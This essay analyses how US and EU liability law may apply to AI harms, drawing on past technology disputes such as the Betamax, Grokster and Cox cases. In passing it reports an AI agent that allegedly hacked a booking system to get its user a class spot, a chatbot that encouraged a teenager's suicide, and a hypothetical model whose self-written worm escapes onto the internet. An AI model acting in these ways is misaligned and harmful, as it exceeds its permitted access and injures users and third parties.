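# What past technology liability battles predict about liability for AI harm

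## AI harms and the legal rules that could cover them

Liability law decides who pays when one party's conduct or product harms another. Courts and lawmakers in the United States and Europe are now working out how it applies to artificial intelligence (AI). When a model does damage, the cost could fall on the company that trained it, the business that deployed it, the person who gave it instructions, or the victim. Disputes over earlier technologies ended in different ways. Carmakers became liable for defective vehicles, while a US federal law blocks most suits against websites over what their users post. Music file-sharing gave way to paid licenses, and software makers used contracts to avoid most of their liability. AI harm is unlikely to follow only one of these outcomes, because its victims are in very different positions.

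### Creators, users and strangers

Some AI harms come from making a model. For example, a developer (the company that trains the model) might copy a novelist's books into its training data without asking or paying her, and the finished model might then write passable fiction that competes with hers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) leaves this harm out of its survey of AI legislation because it covers only the effects of using AI systems. The novelist's claim falls under the federal copyright statute. Users and strangers harmed by a model mostly have to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessly injuring someone.

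Conversations with a finished AI product can harm its users. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a chatbot that encourages an underage user to commit suicide, and points to similar allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025.

AI can also harm people who never used the model. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, describes an Australian who asked his AI agent, a model that can act on websites and accounts by itself, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. Users can also harm third parties by committing crimes with a model's help. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a criminal who uses a poorly safeguarded model to write a computer worm that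 does millions of dollars of damage. They also imagine a case with no outside user to blame, in which a model writes a worm during a developer's own testing and the worm escapes onto the internet.

An AI developer can pay a novelist in advance for permission to use her work. A user has usually accepted terms of service that may limit her later claims. But a company whose booking system an AI agent breaks into may have no agreement with either the developer or the user.

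### The rules in one car accident

Suppose a driver brakes at a crosswalk, but the car does not stop in time and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The liability rule that applies determines whether the pedestrian can collect damages, and from whom.

Under *negligence*, the pedestrian collects only from someone who failed to take reasonable care. If the driver was looking at her phone, she pays. If the carmaker skipped brake tests that the rest of the industry runs, it may have to pay too, since courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If everyone was careful, the pedestrian pays his own medical bills. The duty of care is owed to everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract, so it covers new technologies without a new statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls tort liability "ambient" because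 it applies unless a law removes it. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the US today.

The duty of care in negligence law covers bodily injury and property damage, but it covers lost money or distress alone only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer recovers nothing, even if the developer was careless. The fitness customer who lost a place in class would probably also recover nothing in an American court.

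Under *strict liability*, people are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A driver who hit a pedestrian would have to pay however slowly and attentively she was driving. American law reserves this form of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite as examples, and argues for similar treatment of frontier AI. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Ordinary driving is far too common to qualify. Frontier AI development is a closer call because only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts seldom add activities to the list, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that they are unlikely to add AI if they see it as socially useful.

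*Product liability* turns from the driver to the car and makes sellers answer for injuries from defective products. The car could be defective in any of three ways, which Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint. This one car left the factory with a cracked brake line, and the maker pays even if its quality control was excellent.
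- A design defect lies in the blueprint. Every car of this model has the same weak brakes. Most courts have the jury weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and the pedestrian's best evidence is usually a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used.
- A warning defect is a missing caution. The car needs twice the usual distance to stop when it tows a trailer, and the manual omits this. Here most courts ask whether the maker behaved reasonably.

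"Strict" product liability is strict mainly for manufacturing defects. For design and warnings, it is close to negligence, though this varies by state. Every copy of a given AI model is the same file, so harm will seldom come from a manufacturing defect in one copy. Plaintiffs will mostly have to argue that the developer designed the model badly or failed to warn about its risks.

Plaintiffs also have to establish that a model is a product. If it is a service, like an accountant's advice, ordinary negligence governs. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved this for software. Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can cause. That seems a sensible reason, but it doesn't settle what the law is now. Even if courts agreed, product liability applies to products sold or distributed commercially, so it would miss many harms from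 models that a developer uses only internally, that thieves steal, or that a developer gives away for anyone to download.

With *secondary liability*, one party is liable for a wrong that another committed. If the driver was delivering pizzas on the job, her employer owes the pedestrian for her carelessness, even if the employer was careful. Some scholars would treat a model like that employee and hold the developer liable for its "torts", but Ramakrishnan thinks this idea has serious conceptual problems. Secondary liability is easy to confuse with liability for one's own carelessness. A parking attendant who hands the keys to an obviously drunk driver has been careless himself, and a pedestrian hit by that driver can sue him for it. If a developer releases a model without safeguards and a criminal then uses it, the developer looks more like the attendant than the pizza shop.

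Legislatures can also take claims away. An *immunity* would bar suits against carmakers over crashes, even those caused by a cracked brake line, without requiring anything of carmakers in return. Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what third parties post, works roughly like this, though it does not cover software in general. A *safe harbor* has conditions. It might protect only carmakers that publish their crash tests and recall faulty cars within a month, so the pedestrian could still sue a maker that hid its results. The proposed RISE Act would create a safe harbor for AI tools for doctors, lawyers and other professionals. In remarks quoted by PYMNTS, its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, denied that the bill creates blanket immunity, since developers would have to publicly disclose their models' specifications.

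*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. The pedestrian's home state might let him argue that the car should have had automatic emergency braking. If Congress set a national brake standard and forbade states from requiring more, that argument would fail in every state. Congress could replace the state right to sue with a federal one, but preemption doesn't require it to.

*Negotiated licensing* fits a different kind of wrong, one where the parties can identify each other and agree on a price. If a carmaker copied its brakes from an inventor's patented design, the inventor can find out who uses her work, and she probably wants money, so the two can settle on a fee per car and the carmaker can keep using the design. Nobody can make such a deal with the pedestrian before he is injured, because nobody knows he will be the one hit. Licensing could work for the novelist, but it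 is hard to see how it could help the family of a suicidal teenager or a company that an agent has hacked.

### Whom a victim can sue

A pedestrian hit by a taxi may be able to sue the driver, the taxi company, the carmaker, or the firm that supplied the brakes. AI has a similar chain of possible defendants. The developer trains the model. The deployer, the company or person that puts the model to use, may customize it and connect it to accounts and websites. The user gives it a task. Axios adds the cloud provider that hosts the model, and Curl and Rozenshtein trace the chain back to chip designers.

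Sorting out their shares is harder than with brakes, because a model's behavior depends on both how the developer trained it and what the user told it to do. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an agent goes wrong, or on how careful developers have to be. But Sharkey points out that the supplier of a defective component can be liable for harm caused by the finished product, which would leave a developer exposed to liability for applications that other firms build on its model. California has also enacted AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

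How the developer released the model also matters. If people can use the model only through the developer's own website or interface, the developer can watch for misuse, fix flaws and cut users off. Once it has posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it can do none of this, and users with modest skills can remove the safeguards. One could argue that such a developer had no control over the harm, but a plaintiff's lawyer will argue that it knowingly gave up control.

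A defendant's ability to pay matters as much as its fault. The user who started an agent may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award, so victims have reason to sue the developer. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would class AI systems as products, explicitly addresses this problem. Senator Josh Hawley's office compared the bill to letting parents sue the maker of a defective toy car in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer takes on a developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise the deployer is dismissed from the case, unless the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer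 is then liable in the developer's place and can try to recover the money from it afterwards.

### Who makes the rules

In the US, judges make most tort law, case by case, and each of the 50 states has its own, so the chances of winning a suit over an AI model can vary by state. State legislatures can change that law by statute. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and almost 150 enactments, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision systems. Few of these set broad liability rules. California's SB 243, which lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, is typical in covering one product and one kind of victim.

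Congress can override or add to these rules, but so far it has done little of either. As of early December 2026, the United States has no general AI liability statute, and the main federal law specific to AI, the Take It Down Act, covers nonconsensual intimate images. The outgoing Republican Congress declined to pass restrictions on AI, as Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported in November. The Democrats who take over in January plan bills to clarify when AI companies are liable, but President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The lack of a statute is partly deliberate, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue, in Eastland's account, that existing liability law would work better than new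 rules.

Four federal proposals, none of them law, would expand AI companies' liability, preempt state AI laws, or do both. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, both in civil suits and under criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan also worked on an earlier bipartisan draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

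The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the directive covers AI and other software and allows compensation for psychological harm. An injured European will therefore not have to argue over whether software is a product, though whether it was defective can still be disputed. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8. The directive bars member states from making these rules stricter or laxer, which prevents a patchwork like the American one. People can still bring national claims based on fault or contract.

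### Settling a lawsuit and settling the law

A *settlement pattern* is a lasting arrangement among courts, lawmakers and companies that lets a lawyer tell an injured person roughly what they can claim and from whom. Older technologies might help predict the pattern for AI. A settlement pattern is different from the settlement of a single case. If the carmaker pays the pedestrian and he drops his suit, no court has decided whether the brakes were defective, and the next pedestrian has to start over.

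AI companies have settled lawsuits, but these deals have not set a pattern. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. A federal trial court had refused to dismiss *Garcia*, which gave the family some leverage, but the deal came before any jury verdict or appeals court ruling. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment and that the rest can take years or even decades, so judges get few chances to make new law. Enough private deals can also set a pattern, as when a whole industry starts routinely paying for licenses, but five chatbot cases are far from enough.

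## How well past cases forecast legal outcomes

Lawyers already use past cases to predict how AI suits will end. Juries in New Mexico and California held Meta liable for designing a system it knew would harm children. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) then suggested that an Illinois court might well hold OpenAI liable on similar reasoning. The insurer Nippon Life brought the Illinois suit over legal advice from ChatGPT, which told a woman that her attorney was wrong. The plaintiffs in the Meta and Illinois cases all blame a company's design choices. But the Meta cases were about injured children, while Nippon Life is a company complaining about unlicensed legal advice. A forecaster who started from a different past case could easily predict a different outcome.

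### Forecasting by analogy, step by step

Consider the novelist whose books a developer copied to train a model. A forecaster who wants to know how disputes like hers will end could work through four steps:

1. Write down the possible endings. Developers might win outright, pay for licenses, get immunity from Congress, or face damages so large that they stop using the books.
2. List as many earlier disputes as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are. The list might include the VCR, Napster and library photocopiers.
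3. Describe each dispute by the same features, then rate its similarity to the novelist's from 0 to 10. Napster might get a 7, because organized rights holders faced a company that depended on their work. The VCR might get a 4, because home users did the copying.
4. Take the ending of the highest-rated dispute as the forecast. Here that would be licensing.

These ratings are invented, and someone else might rate the VCR above Napster, but they would have to write down why. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people otherwise find one case that supports their forecast and stop looking. Their example is US officials who approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, because a similar site at Milford Haven in Britain seemed safe. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled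 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

### Tests of the method

In a 2007 journal article, Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a phone company and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They wrote a short description of each conflict, disguised those that had already ended, and listed three to six possible outcomes. They emailed the descriptions to experts on conflict or forecasting. Some experts simply picked an outcome. Others listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each analogy's ending to one of the listed outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the top-rated analogy as the forecast.

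| Source of the forecast | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts' top-rated analogy | 46% |
| Same, from experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Same, from experts with two or more | 56% |
| Same, with two or more and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The experts barely beat guessing when they relied on their own judgment. They overruled their analogies 22 times and were right in 25% of those cases, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45%. More years of experience in managing conflicts did not make the analogies more accurate.

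Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. Analogies were also less accurate than unaided judgment on the nurses' dispute, at 57% against 73%.

Later tests found smaller gains from analogies for people working alone. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government programs, a laptop subsidy for students and an internet safety course for parents. Analogies cut the average error by 8.4% compared with unaided judgment, but increased the error on two of the five questions. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's, cut the average error by 27%. One group of five experts who pooled their analogies over dinner cut it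 by 54.4%.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami had business students predict how many goals a disguised space mission would achieve. With five possible answers, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Unaided students were right 22.6% of the time, students using analogies 27.3%, and groups pooling analogies 57.1%. But the same pool of students tried the three methods in turn over about a week, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, so it is unclear how much groups help.

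None of these tests covered court rulings, let alone legal arrangements that take decades to form. Analogies seem likely to predict AI liability better than gut feeling does, especially when the forecaster uses several, but still to be wrong about half the time.

### The disputes that reach a verdict

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the cases that go to trial are not a representative sample of all disputes.

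Suppose the pedestrian at the crosswalk sues the carmaker for $1 million. A trial would cost the two sides $300,000 between them, and settling would cost $100,000. A settlement therefore saves them $200,000, and they should be able to agree on one unless they disagree badly about who would win. In Priest and Klein's model, the case goes to trial only if

P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

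where P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, C is the total cost of a trial, S is the total cost of settling, and J is the damages. Here the pedestrian's estimate would have to exceed the carmaker's by more than 20 percentage points.

Gaps that large mostly arise in close cases. Each side judges how careless the carmaker was, with some error. If the carmaker's conduct was near the threshold for liability, a modest error changes a side's estimate of the odds a lot. The pedestrian might think he has a 50% chance of winning while the carmaker puts it at 16%, so they go to trial. If the brakes were obviously terrible, the same difference in how they read the facts might lead the pedestrian to estimate 99.9% and the carmaker 97.8%, so they settle. The VCR case is consistent with this, since the Supreme Court decided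 it by a single vote.

Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of tried cases if both sides had equal stakes and could accurately predict trial outcomes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, find only modest support for this, but strong support for the claim that tried cases are unusual. In one study they describe, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a real medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. In other settings, the stronger cases may be the ones fought out. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the cases that the parties fought out and 37% of those they had attempted to settle. A study of New York City cases found almost no difference in value between settlements and trial awards.

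AI injury suits probably resemble the malpractice claims. A developer has its own chat logs and test results, so it often knows better than the family suing it whether it would lose. It also has more at stake than any one family, because a bad precedent would help every later plaintiff. Both are reasons to settle the worst cases and fight the others. If developers do this, they will look safer from liability in court rulings than they are.

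Verdicts still carry some information. Klerman and Lee conclude that changes in how often plaintiffs win can reveal something about the law. They put the US settlement rate at only around two-thirds, because judges dispose of many cases without a trial. Priest and Klein thought that almost all US cases settle, which would make the few trials very unrepresentative.

### The disputes that people remember

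Memory adds a second bias. Nikolopoulos and colleagues note that forecasters tend to recall unusual or inappropriate cases. The VCR and Napster cases are famous because each changed an industry. Far fewer people remember that the Supreme Court split evenly over library photocopying in 1975 and set no national precedent.

Courts seem to apply ordinary negligence and contract law to most new technologies, case by case, and historians rarely write about this. A list of famous liability battles therefore probably exaggerates how often a new technology leads to a new liability rule. Relying on ordinary law is a serious possibility for AI too.

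### How the choice of comparison steers policy

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" to "weapon", in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. The survey describes how an analogy can influence policy by affecting what people invent, what scholars study, which risks get onto the agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislatures and courts respond. Calling AI a product, for example, points policymakers toward product safety rules, which may miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the model.

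The comparison a court chooses can decide who pays. If a chatbot is like a search engine, Section 230 might protect its developer when the chatbot links to false information. If the chatbot writes original content, the developer is probably liable for that content. Artists who sued the companies behind image generators called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Critics of that comparison likened the generators to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would make training look lawful.

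Maas reviewed existing research and did not measure how much analogies sway judges. One experiment in the review suggests a limited effect. People who read about crime described as a "beast" favored tougher policing more often than those who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favored it.

A forecast based on an analogy can also prove correct because judges accept the analogy. Forecasters therefore have to ask which analogy courts will find persuasive as well as which one fits best, and well-funded lawyers on both sides are trying to influence the courts' choice.

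### Six features for comparing cases

Six features seem most useful for comparing past liability fights with AI:

- Whether the harm came from the defendant's own act or a user's. VCR owners did the taping, so the film studios had to argue that Sony was liable for what its customers did.
- Whether the harm was bodily, financial or to legal rights. People hurt in car crashes had a much easier time in tort law than people who only lost money.
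- Whether the victims were organized and able to bargain. A few record companies could license much of the world's popular music, but crash victims had nothing to license.
- Whether lawful uses dominated. Most VCR owners taped shows to watch later, while Napster's users mostly swapped music they had no right to copy.
- Whether the defendant could pay. Napster went bankrupt, while carmakers could buy insurance and raise prices.
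- Whether legislators acted before or after the courts. Judges developed most of the law on defective cars, but Congress passed Section 230 when courts had barely begun to rule on websites.

The three kinds of AI victim look quite different on most of these features in the US:

| Feature | Novelist whose books trained a model | Teenager harmed by a chatbot | Company hacked by an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
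| Whose act | The developer's | The model's, in reply to the user | The agent's, its user's or both |
| Kind of harm | Legal rights and income | Bodily | Mostly financial |
| Organized victims | Yes, through publishers and authors' groups | Barely | No |
| Mostly lawful uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to pay | Good for large developers | Good for large developers | Good for large developers, poor for most users |
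| Who acted first | Courts | Both at once | Neither yet |

These features can't be weighted statistically because they outnumber the well-known past cases, so many different weightings would fit those cases equally well. Better evidence comes from the details of each dispute, such as the reasons judges gave and what made companies agree to pay.

### Existing forecasts of AI liability

A few forecasts of AI lawsuits exist, mostly about copyright. In late April 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave the New York Times a 70.5% chance of winning its copyright suit against OpenAI, as Gallagher (2026) reported. An undated listing, Solflare's *New York Times wins OpenAI lawsuit?*, shows a 61% chance. The listing's rules require a court to find OpenAI liable, so even a large settlement would apparently not count as a win.

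Other forecasts cover the size of payments. On October 30, 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 15.5% chance that a US court would impose a fine or payment of at least $100 million over AI training data before 2026 (*Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay*, 2025). That forecast combined 104 forecasters, with bots allowed. Another version of the question on the site stood at 10%, with 59 forecasters. A small play-money market, Mantic's *Will OpenAI lose over $1B in Sora-related lawsuits?*, gives a 15% chance that OpenAI will owe more than $1 billion in suits over its video generator. This market counts settlements as well as judgments, which makes it a better guide to what OpenAI might pay.

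In late April, Kalshi traders gave Elon Musk a 53.5% chance of winning his suit against OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit status. He lost in May. According to JBizNews' *Musk Insists Sam Altman ‘Stole A Charity’*, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. One loss at roughly even odds is almost no evidence of how accurate the market is. But it does show that a case can end on a filing deadline, which a comparison with the VCR or Napster would not have predicted.

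None of these questions covers injured users or strangers, so the evidence on their claims is mostly expert opinion. In Northeastern University's *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* (May 2026), the media professor John Wihbey said it is "not that easy" to prove that a technology harmed a particular person. This is an obstacle for families who sue over a suicide, but it matters less for a company whose server logs show an AI agent breaking in.

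## The VCR and the protection of tools with lawful uses

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home videocassette recorder (VCR). Sony had copied nothing itself, but the studios argued that it was liable because it sold customers the machine they used to tape films and shows off the air. Sony won, and technology companies still rely on the resulting rule that a company selling a tool with substantial lawful uses is not liable for copyright infringement just because some buyers misuse it. An AI developer whose customers misuse a model would like the same protection.

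### The case against the Betamax

The studios wanted damages from Sony, a share of its profits, and an injunction that would either stop Betamax sales or force Sony to make machines that couldn't record copyrighted broadcasts. The one Betamax owner they named as a defendant, William Griffiths, was a client of their own law firm, and they asked for nothing from him.

To win, the studios had to prove that VCR owners broke copyright law by taping programs and that Sony was liable for it. Both sides surveyed several hundred owners in 1978, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) gives both sets of results. Most owners mainly used the machine for time-shifting, which means recording a program to watch once later and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners did this half or most of the time. In Sony's survey, 81.9% watched at least as much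 regular television as they had before buying the machine. But many owners also kept tapes, and at least 40% of those in the studios' survey had more than ten.

Sony also showed that many broadcasters didn't mind home taping. Officials from the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection to it. An educational station in Los Angeles published a guide that permitted at least some taping of 62 of its 107 programs. Fred Rogers, whose children's show reached more than three million families a day, told the court that taping helped parents show it at a convenient time. The studios admitted that the Betamax had not yet cost them anything.

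The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1981, reasoning that people bought the machine mainly to copy television and that nearly all television was copyrighted. It suggested that Sony might pay a continuing royalty. The Supreme Court heard arguments twice before ruling for Sony, 5–4, in January 1984.

### The test and the dissent

The copyright statute did not specify when a seller is liable for a buyer's infringement, so Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, someone who sells an ordinary product with other uses does not infringe a patent merely because a buyer uses it to infringe. Stevens applied the rule to *contributory infringement*, which is secondary liability for helping someone else infringe a copyright. The majority held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement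 if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

The word "capable" makes this test easy to pass. The majority did not need to know what share of taping was lawful, a figure the trial judge had declined to work out. One substantial lawful use was enough, and time-shifting qualified, partly because many program owners allowed it. Even where they didn't, the majority considered it *fair use*. This exception permits some copying without the owner's consent, and the majority applied it because time-shifting was private and noncommercial and the studios had not shown that it was likely to hurt them.

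Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Sony should be liable if virtually all use of the VCR was infringing, and he would have sent the case back for a finding on how people actually used it. He thought only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" could fail the majority's test. He also argued that the VCR had created a new market of people who would pay to watch programs when it suited them, and that the studios deserved a share of it. Authors now make much the same argument about AI training data.

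Blackmun did not think liability required a ban. A court could have ordered a royalty instead, or Sony might have built a recorder that let broadcasters "jam" the taping of particular programs.

Sony did very little about unlawful taping. Its instruction booklet warned that recording copyrighted programs might be illegal, but its advertisements suggested taping "favorite shows" and "classic movies" with no visible warning. After the ruling, Sony had no legal reason to do more, because the machine's lawful uses already protected it. Adding a jamming circuit would have raised costs and annoyed customers.

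### What happened to film and music

In 1982 the film industry's chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, told Congress that the VCR was to film producers what the Boston Strangler was to a woman home alone. The industry had badly misjudged the machine, and the losses it feared did not arrive. The studios began selling films on tape, and by the late 1980s home video brought Hollywood more money than American movie theaters did. Most of that money came from rentals and sales of prerecorded films, so it doesn't prove that home taping was harmless.

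The music industry got a compromise from Congress. Digital audio tape, which reached American stores around 1990, made near-perfect copies, and songwriters and music publishers sued Sony over it. They dropped the suit as part of a deal that became the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Under the act, makers and importers of digital audio recorders and blank media pay 2% of the price of recorders and 3% of the price of blank discs and tapes into a fund for record companies, performers, songwriters and publishers. The recorders must also include a control that lets people copy an original recording but blocks copies of the copy. In exchange, copyright owners cannot sue over consumers' noncommercial recording with these devices.

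Unlike the Betamax ruling, the act got musicians paid and gave manufacturers certainty even if a court later decided that home copying was unlawful. But it did not cover general-purpose computers, and within a few years people were copying most of their music on those. In 1999 an appeals court held that the act did not cover an early portable MP3 player either. A levy on AI models would have to define "model", and that definition could go out of date just as fast.

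### Liability for encouraging infringement

File-sharing software was a harder case than the VCR. Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away programs that let users copy files directly from each other's computers. People could share anything, but as on Napster, they mostly shared music and films they had no right to copy. An appeals court read the Betamax ruling as protecting both companies.

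The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005. It held that a company can be liable for infringement it deliberately encourages, even if its product also has lawful uses. There was plenty of evidence that the companies had encouraged infringement. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services and built no filters, and their revenue grew with heavy use of the software. The Court noted that a company is not liable merely for failing to take steps to prevent infringement, so the missing filters would not have been enough alone.

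### Cox and the limits of knowledge

The next big case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). By then Sony owned one of the world's largest record companies and was on the other side. Sony Music and other labels sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, for continuing to serve customers who pirated music. The facts look bad for Cox. A monitoring firm hired by the labels sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years. Cox sent warnings, then suspended accounts, and considered termination after 13 notices. It terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the firm identified.

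In 2019 a jury found that Cox had willfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded the labels $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work. Cox could not use the copyright safe harbor for internet companies because a court had earlier found its policy on repeat infringers inadequate. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the damages but still held Cox liable for contributory infringement, because it had kept supplying connections it knew customers would use to infringe.

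On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Copyright owners can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Courts had previously asked whether a company knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The majority seems to have discarded that standard. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) argues that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

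Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the two-route limit. She would have kept the older doctrine of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes treat people as intending what they know is practically certain to happen. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox knew less, because each notice identified only a connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

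Sotomayor also worried about how providers would respond to the ruling. Under the majority's rule, a provider can knowingly sell a connection to a customer who explains that a competitor cut him off after years of piracy. Cox could drop its warning system without much legal risk, and its own lawyer conceded that the safe harbor would no longer do anything. The majority did mention Cox's warnings as evidence that the company had discouraged infringement, so some effort may still help a company in court, but that is a weak incentive.

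### When users break the law with AI

Suppose a user asks a general image model for pictures of a famous cartoon character, prints them on T-shirts and sells them. The developer knows some users do this. Under *Cox*, that knowledge does not make the developer liable for contributory infringement, because the model has many lawful uses. The character's owner would have to show that the developer encouraged the copying, perhaps by advertising the model as a source of free merchandise designs. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it generally harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

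A court that followed Sotomayor's reasoning might be less lenient with AI developers than with Cox. A developer that runs its own model can usually see which account made a request and what it asked for, so it may know far more than Cox, which knew only that someone in a house was pirating songs.

Her reasoning matters outside copyright too, because she took it from two cases about violence. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding an ISIS attack, and in 2025 it refused to hold gunmakers liable for aiding sales to Mexican cartels. In neither case were the defendants liable just because they knew generally that some people misused their products. Someone who sued an AI developer for aiding a crime would face the same obstacle, though detailed chat logs might overcome it.

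### The White House clause on misuse

The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on March 20, 2026, recommends laws for Congress to pass. One recommendation would extend something like the VCR rule well beyond copyright. As the law firm Steptoe paraphrases it in *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, states should not be permitted to penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

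If Congress enacted the clause, a state could not fine the developer of a poorly safeguarded model for an attack by a criminal who used the model to write a computer worm. It is less clear whether the worm's victims could still sue the developer for negligence. "Penalize" might cover only fines and similar punishments, but Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, reads the clause as recommending that states not hold developers liable at all. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists what states would keep, including general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but the list does not clearly include ordinary negligence law.

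The clause would not cover a case in which a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, because no third party has broken the law. It probably would not protect the developer of the agent that allegedly hacked a fitness booking system either, since the user had only asked for a place in a class.

Harder cases mix a developer's design choices with a user's conduct. Tran thinks a specific design duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have crisis-prevention protocols, would likely survive. A broader duty to keep monitoring users and updating safeguards would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what its users did. States might therefore stick to narrow rules.

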